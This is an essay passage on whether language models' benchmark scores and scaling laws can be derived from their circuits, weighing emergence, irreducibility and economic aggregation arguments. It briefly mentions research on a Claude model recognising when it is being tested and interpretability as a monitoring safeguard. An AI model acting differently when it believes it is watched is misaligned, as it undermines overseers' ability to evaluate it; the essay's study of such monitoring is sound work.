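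Someone can use the bell curve without knowing whether it came from dice or coins, so universality supports the claim that people can state a law without the details. But it undermines the claim that they can't derive the law from a lower-level description, because they need such a description to show that the details are irrelevant. The details are also irrelevant only under certain conditions. If the quantities are not independent, or if their variance is infinite, the result may not be a bell curve. Critics of Batterman and Rice can therefore reply that the members of a universality class do share features, namely the ones that the demonstration requires.

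In Liu and Gore's universality proposal for language models, the scaling exponent would be like the shape of the bell curve, and the coefficients would be like its variance, which still depends on the details. The proposal does not demonstrate this for circuits. Doing so would require describing how circuits can differ between networks and proving that the effect of these differences on the exponent vanishes as networks grow. Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments suggest that any universality class has limits, since the exponents in their small transformers changed with the training data.

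### Natural selection as a sum

Biologists and philosophers have a related dispute about natural selection. The traditional view treats it as a cause that pushes a population in a certain direction. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, regard selection as a statistical trend that emerges from births, deaths and matings. Denis Walsh and Tim Lewens have defended the same position with Ariew.

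The argument starts from an ambiguity in the word "fitness". In ordinary explanations, it means an advantage an animal gets from its inherited traits, such as good eyesight. In the equations of population genetics, it means the rate at which a gene or trait is expected to spread. The second kind of fitness can't cause evolution because it is a measure of evolution. Similarly, an investment's expected return doesn't cause the investment to grow.

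Matthen and Ariew's second premise is that the factors in evolution don't add up as forces do in Newton's mechanics. Sober had proposed in 1984 that selection, mutation and chance (or "drift") act as separate forces on a population. Matthen and Ariew object that these factors have no common unit. No general rule combines a species' speed, weakness, resistance to malaria and care for its young into one number. They also deny that chance is a separate factor. Four tosses of a fair coin are six times as likely to give two heads as four, but the same physical set-up explains both results, and no extra force called chance produces the four heads.

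They conclude that selection is what one gets by adding up what happens to individuals. A theorem by the geneticist C. C. Li expresses this in its most general form. Let a population consist of several types, where type i makes up a share q_i and grows at rate r_i. The overall growth rate is the average r̄ = Σ q_i r_i. Types that grow faster than average increase their share, at a rate of q_i(r_i − r̄), and therefore

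rate of change of r̄ = Σ r_i q_i (r_i − r̄) = variance of the growth rates

Matthen and Ariew illustrate the theorem with money. Someone puts $100 into a fund that grows by 6% a year and $100 into one that grows by 2%. At first, the whole investment grows by 4% a year. The variance of the two growth rates is 0.0004, so by the theorem the overall rate should rise by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year, and it does. After 40 years the first fund holds about $1,029 and the second about $221, and the overall rate is 5.3%. The theorem holds regardless of what makes the funds grow.

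The calculation that turns success rates into a curve of repeated attempts is a law of the same kind. Such laws don't specify where the rates come from, and a researcher could still derive the rates from mechanisms. Matthen and Ariew insist that a full explanation has to specify the underlying system, and they use inheritance as an example. If offspring blended their parents' traits, as Darwin supposed, variation would run out too quickly for large evolutionary changes, so the theory needs genes that parents pass on intact. They therefore agree that people can state the general law without the details, but they hold that the details affect its results.

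Their point about forces also applies to ablation. Because the effects of attention heads interact, there is often no correct way to divide a model's accuracy among them. But anyone who knows the composition rule can still derive the accuracy.

Causalists, who hold that selection is a cause, can appeal to intervention. If a keeper fences off the cliffs that short-sighted animals fall from, good eyesight stops spreading, which suggests that differences in eyesight were causing the spread. In 2007 Shapiro and Sober accused the statistical school of treating selection as a by-product that causes nothing. *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection* answers that the school's account of explanation doesn't require this, and compares that account to Francis Galton's explanation of why the children of very tall parents are usually closer to average height. *Evolution is About Populations,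 But Its Causes are About Individuals* distinguishes causalists who locate the causes in individuals from those who locate them in populations.

This dispute matters less for deriving aggregates than one might expect, because both sides accept that births and deaths have ordinary causes and that the change in population is births minus deaths.

### A physics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues, including Michaud, who developed the quantization model of scaling, propose a science of neural networks called learning mechanics. It would describe how training changes a network, mostly through coarse aggregate statistics, and would aim to predict the typical case accurately rather than give worst-case guarantees, as compact proofs do.

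As evidence that such a theory is possible, Simon and colleagues cite simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics easier, and phenomena that recur across many architectures. They also cite simple empirical laws, grouping scaling laws with Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler found his laws by fitting observations, and Newton later derived them. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws as an open problem.

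They expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to support each other, as physics and biology do. Learning mechanics would be like physics, and interpretability would be like biology, since it studies the particular structures inside trained networks. They hope that a theory of training will give interpretability firmer foundations, for instance by identifying which variables in a large model matter. They do not want a theory of everything in a network, which they compare to a map as large and detailed as the world, and so of little use.

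Simon and colleagues want laws that can be derived, so theirs is not another argument for autonomy. They first require the theory to start from a basic description of training: the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule that updates the weights. They allow assumptions about the weights only as temporary tools, which the theory should eventually explain. Researchers can measure all of these ingredients, so Simon and colleagues see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information.

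Learning mechanics would therefore be reductionist about training but leave open whether a derivation has to go through circuits. It could derive the circuits from the training rule and then the loss from the circuits, as the quantization model does in outline with its discrete skills. It could also derive the loss directly, as Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction from text statistics nearly does. In that case, the scaling law would follow from low-level facts without any mention of circuits.

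The comparison with physics and biology is less helpful here, because physicists and biologists mostly ask about different quantities, while interpretability researchers and people who study training may want to predict the same benchmark score. For example, the average scores of the two models trained by Şahin and colleagues diverged when the right answer was missing from the examples. An interpretability researcher could predict this gap by finding that one model relies on copying and the other doesn't. Someone with a theory of training might predict it without looking inside either model, because the two training runs differed in a known way.

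## Can the parts be known while the whole stays out of reach?

A critic can accept that a model's circuits determine everything it does and still deny that anyone could derive a benchmark score from them. The claim is that the derivation is too difficult, or even mathematically impossible, not that lower-level details make no difference. The arguments for it come from physics, information theory, economics and the theory of computation, and each rests on assumptions that language models may or may not meet.

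### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the best-known version of this argument in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepts that all ordinary matter obeys a few fundamental laws, but rejects the "constructionist hypothesis" that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the universe from them.

One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. Quantum mechanics implies that a molecule in a stationary state can't favour one orientation over its mirror image. Ammonia meets this condition because its nitrogen atom passes back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. A sugar molecule made by a living organism has about 40 atoms and never flips. The same laws apply to all three molecules, but the symmetry of those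 laws no longer helps to describe the largest one. Anderson calls this broken symmetry, and it becomes mathematically exact only for infinitely many particles.

Another example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. The delay shows that a derivation may need concepts that nobody would think of by looking at the laws alone. But physicists did eventually explain superconductivity, so it is not evidence that such derivations are impossible.

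Anderson expects analysis of the most complex systems to be fruitful and synthesis to be "all but impossible". Interpretability research has roughly fit this pattern so far. Researchers have often used a model's components to explain its known successes and failures, but have seldom used them to predict a score before anyone had measured it.

### The weather

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI. It describes models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. It argues that scientists study such systems from the top down. For example, meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere.

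The comparison supports them less than it seems to, because traditional weather forecasting works upwards from an intermediate level. For decades, forecasters have computed the weather from physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, on a grid of cells often several kilometres wide. These equations have a basis in the mechanics of molecules, and Deng, Hani and Ma have derived equations of fluid flow from colliding spheres. Forecasters still need approximate formulas for anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud, and they adjust these formulas to observations. Newer forecasting systems learn from past weather instead of starting from physical equations.

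Circuits and features, like the grid cells in a weather model, are an intermediate level of description. Interpretability researchers use them instead of trying to explain an answer one multiplication at a time. Meteorologists know that the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each cell are enough for a useful forecast, but nobody has found a comparable list of quantities for a language model.

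In other ways, models are easier to study than the weather. Besides knowing every weight, researchers can measure and change any activation as precisely as they like and repeat an experiment exactly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. Averages can also be easier to predict than single events. A forecast for a particular day is of little use more than about two weeks ahead, but anyone can predict that London will be warmer next July than next January.

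### What emergence would require

Critics of bottom-up work often say that a model's abilities are emergent. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think that AI researchers use this word too loosely, for any ability that appears suddenly or that nobody trained the model to have. They reserve it for cases where a few large-scale variables are enough to predict what a system does. These variables "screen off" the small-scale details, meaning that the details add nothing to the prediction. For example, the mass and pressure of a fluid screen off the positions of its molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change.

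For a language model, the details to screen off are the weights and activations. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour alone can't establish emergence, because a jump in a score doesn't show that the network has reorganised internally. They say researchers must also identify the large-scale variables and the local mechanisms that produce them. On this view, a claim of emergence is a reason to continue interpretability research.

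Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence so far suggestive but incomplete. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contain a representation of the board, which looks like a compact large-scale variable. But another study described this representation as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose legal moves.

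They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour arises from many simple, nearly identical parts, as in a gas or a crystal. Brains, economies and language models show "knowledge-in" emergence, where the parts have absorbed structure from a complicated environment and learning has changed each one individually. These differences between the parts are a more serious obstacle than their number. In the extreme case, a network would mirror every detail of its training text, and it would neither need nor contain a simpler internal model. Circuits that recur across many inputs and models, such as induction heads, suggest that language models are not at this extreme.

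### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the size of models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could hold in mind might have to fit into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If such a short explanation existed, they reason, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Compressing the model's behaviour into a short explanation would also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the risky ones.

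The argument assumes that the explanation has to cover what the model does on every input. An explanation of the model's average behaviour can leave out much more. A telephone directory with a million entries won't fit into a paragraph, but instructions for looking up a number will, along with the fact that 3% of the entries are out of date. If callers use all entries equally often, that is enough to work out how often they will dial a wrong number.

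How much the rare cases matter depends on the aggregate. Suppose a simplified account of a model gives the same answers as the model on all but 1% of a benchmark's questions. The account's accuracy can't differ from the model's by more than one percentage point. That is precise enough for a model that scores 80%, but the account may explain none of the errors of a model that scores 99.5%, because all of those errors could be on questions where the account and the model disagree.

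Rare cases have a larger effect on the loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of one in 10,000, the loss on that token is 9.2. If this happens on 1% of tokens, it adds 0.092 to the average. For a model with a loss of 2, that is 4.6% of the total, roughly the improvement that Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts from doubling the number of parameters. An account that ignored such tokens could therefore miss much of the difference in loss between a model and one twice its size. As with rare quanta, a derivation would need the tokens' frequency and their effect on the loss, but not a description of each one.

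Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that explanations have to compress, and add that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe takes more detail than roughly steering a model. They also concede that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard the existence of such understandable processes as a mere assumption.

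So the two sides agree on what is unproven. The evidence is mixed even for tiny networks. Researchers have a short explanation of the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, but only a partial explanation of ARC's 432-parameter network. The conjecture matters less to ARC because it doesn't need explanations that people can understand.

### Rational consumers and unruly markets

A theorem in economics shows how little one can learn about a whole from the consistent behaviour of its parts. It concerns excess demand, the amount of a good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. A rational consumer chooses the best bundle of goods they can afford, which makes their choices consistent in several ways. Economists hoped that the market as a whole would be consistent in the same ways.

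The rationality of individual consumers puts very few limits on their total demand. In *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972), Sonnenschein proved that the total excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial within a range of prices. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu soon extended the result, now called the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. Apart from extreme prices, a population of rational consumers can produce almost any continuous pattern of excess demand, provided that the pattern stays the same when all prices double and the total value of excess demand over all goods is zero.

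Grodal (1992), in *On Distributional Assumptions in Demand Theory*, explains why. A price change makes consumers switch between goods in a predictable way, but it also makes them richer or poorer, which can push demand in either direction. For each consumer, some combinations of price changes have no income effect. These combinations differ from person to person, and with enough different consumers, no combination avoids the income effect for everyone.

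In an invented example, farmers own 100 sacks of grain and townspeople own 100 bolts of cloth. One group always wants equal amounts of grain and cloth, and the other wants three bolts for every sack. A bolt costs 1, and the price of a sack rises from 1 to 2. The table shows how many sacks the whole population wants to consume.

| Who wants equal amounts | Sacks wanted at a price of 1 | Sacks wanted at a price of 2 |
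|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 75 | 87 |
| Townspeople | 75 | 73 |

In the first row, demand for grain rises when its price doubles, because the farmers become richer and want a lot of grain. Everyone is rational in both rows, and the tastes and goods are the same. The rows differ only in which tastes the grain owners have.

Economists responded by studying the distribution of consumers. In *On the "Law of Demand"*, Hildenbrand (1983) considered people who all follow the same consistent spending rule but have different amounts to spend. If larger amounts are always rarer than smaller ones, prices and market demand move in opposite directions. Real spending doesn't have exactly this distribution, so others looked for weaker conditions. In one case Grodal describes, the income effects are well behaved if the standard deviation of incomes is more than 0.59 times their mean. The measured ratio is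 typically around 0.7.

Härdle, Hildenbrand and Jerison (1991), in *Empirical Evidence on the Law of Demand*, estimated average income effects from British household data and found that they met a sufficient condition for the law of demand. In *Market Demand* (1992), Hildenbrand concluded that the law comes mainly from the variety of households, and that individual rationality plays only a minor role. The power law for repeated attempts similarly comes from the variety of problems in a benchmark.

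The theorem applies when someone knows that each part works well but not how the parts are distributed. Interpretability researchers are in this position if they know only how often each mechanism succeeds, as in the example of mechanisms A and B. But they can measure the missing facts by running the same language model on the same questions with one mechanism switched off, then with another. Economists can't make a household live through the same year again at different prices, so Härdle and colleagues had to make an extra assumption about how households differ.

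In another respect, economists have the easier problem, because individual demands add up to market demand, while the effects of a transformer's components often interact. Each measurement of overlap also applies to only one model and one set of questions, so it may not carry over to a larger model.

### When running the system is the only way to predict it

A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all million steps. The 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that advanced AI systems acting in the world will plausibly be irreducible. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do is to run it in exactly the same environment, and studying its circuits provides no shortcut. According to the essay, simplified models can still make reliable predictions, but these will probably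 be limited in scope.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether irreducibility rules out simpler predictions. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and searched for a new rule that would predict how the blocks change.

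They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule, in which a block stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink from both ends, and it is easy to calculate when they will disappear. Rule 110 is known to be irreducible, because it can carry out any computation. It too has a predictable simplified version, but a trivial one, which shows only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first step. A system can therefore be unpredictable in detail and still have some predictable larger features, though these may not be the interesting ones.

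A reply to the 2022 essay makes the same point with the chess program AlphaZero. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

Irreducibility is also less of a problem for the aggregates considered here. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of steps, so running it on one question is easy. Averaging over a vast number of inputs is harder, but computing an average can take less computation than the separate runs, as ARC's algorithm for random networks shows. The essay's argument is stronger for long tasks in which a model acts on its environment and reacts to the results.

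### Averages that nobody can compute

The strongest mathematical result concerns a simple model of magnets, the two-dimensional Ising lattice. Each point of a grid holds a spin of 0 or 1 that interacts only with its four neighbours. The magnetisation is the share of spins that are 1 when the lattice is in its lowest-energy state. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, proved that no general method can calculate the magnetisation from the interactions, even though the same small pattern of interactions repeats across an infinite grid.

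The proof turns the lattice into a computer:

1. Gu and colleagues design small blocks of spins that act as logic gates. When a block is in its lowest-energy state, the spins on one edge are the correct output for the spins on the opposite edge.
2. They tile the grid with these blocks so that each layer holds the next step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field fixes the spins along one side, which sets the starting state. The lowest-energy state of the whole lattice then contains the automaton's entire history.
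3. Some cellular automata can run any computer program. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, and the long-run share of cells that are 1 can depend on the answer.
4. They add large "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all 0 or all 1 depending on the cell they copy. These blocks dominate the magnetisation, so anyone who could calculate it would also learn something that no method can determine.

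This result is directly relevant because it is about an average in a system whose local rules are completely known. But it depends on the lattice being infinite. Gu and colleagues grant that most scientists consider the behaviour of any finite system computable. They reply that physicists need ideas such as phase transitions, which are exact only for infinite systems, to understand finite ones.

A language model, a benchmark and the length of the answers are finite, so every average over the benchmark is computable. A scaling exponent comes closer to the infinite case if it is supposed to hold for networks of unlimited size. But nobody has proved that such exponents are uncomputable, and researchers fit them to a finite range of models.

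A computable property may still be hard to compute. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the uncomputable properties of infinite lattices with NP-complete properties of finite ones. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that finds them in every case. As with deliberately scrambled programs, this difficulty concerns the hardest cases. Gu and colleagues designed their lattices to be hard, so trained networks may be easier.

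### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. A researcher might record a model's activations on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honesty, and take the average difference as a direction. Adding this direction to the activations or removing it can change the model's behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack.

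The best argument proponents give for studying representations instead of individual components is that models often keep the same overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part, and research on self-repair supports this. But researchers who can change a behaviour by altering a representation still can't calculate from that alone how often the behaviour occurs. To predict a benchmark score, they would also need to know how often the benchmark's questions activate the representation and how reliably the right answer follows.

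Researchers could test whether a representation screens off a model's circuits, in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, by comparing models that have different circuits but the same values of that representation across a set of questions. If it does, the models should have the same accuracy.

The best argument for working from the bottom up is that knowing the mechanisms gives researchers reasons for a prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that researchers know only from its outputs to an oracle, which they can trust because it has been right before. But a good record is little help in predicting how the model will handle new kinds of questions. There it helps to know the mechanism, for example that the model relies on copying. Kästner and Crook agree with critics that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, but they see mechanistic interpretability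 as the remedy.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers switched data sets. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". That judgement is too harsh on what researchers have learned about particular mechanisms, such as induction heads, but fair if the goal is to derive a large model's benchmark score.

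Some leading researchers have since lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. The summary of an interview Wiblin recorded with him in July 2025 suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a useful safeguard alongside other techniques. This would help with monitoring but would often be too little to derive a score. If an answer depends on five concepts, and a method independently detects each one 90% of the time, it detects all five only 59% of the time.

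One commenter on Nanda's proposal objected that nobody can predict how basic science will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The change of direction is evidence that complete reverse-engineering is too slow for a team with urgent goals, but it doesn't show that complete reverse-engineering is impossible.

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues proposed a learning mechanics that combines parts of both approaches. It would describe a network by coarse statistics and derive the laws governing those statistics from how the network was trained.
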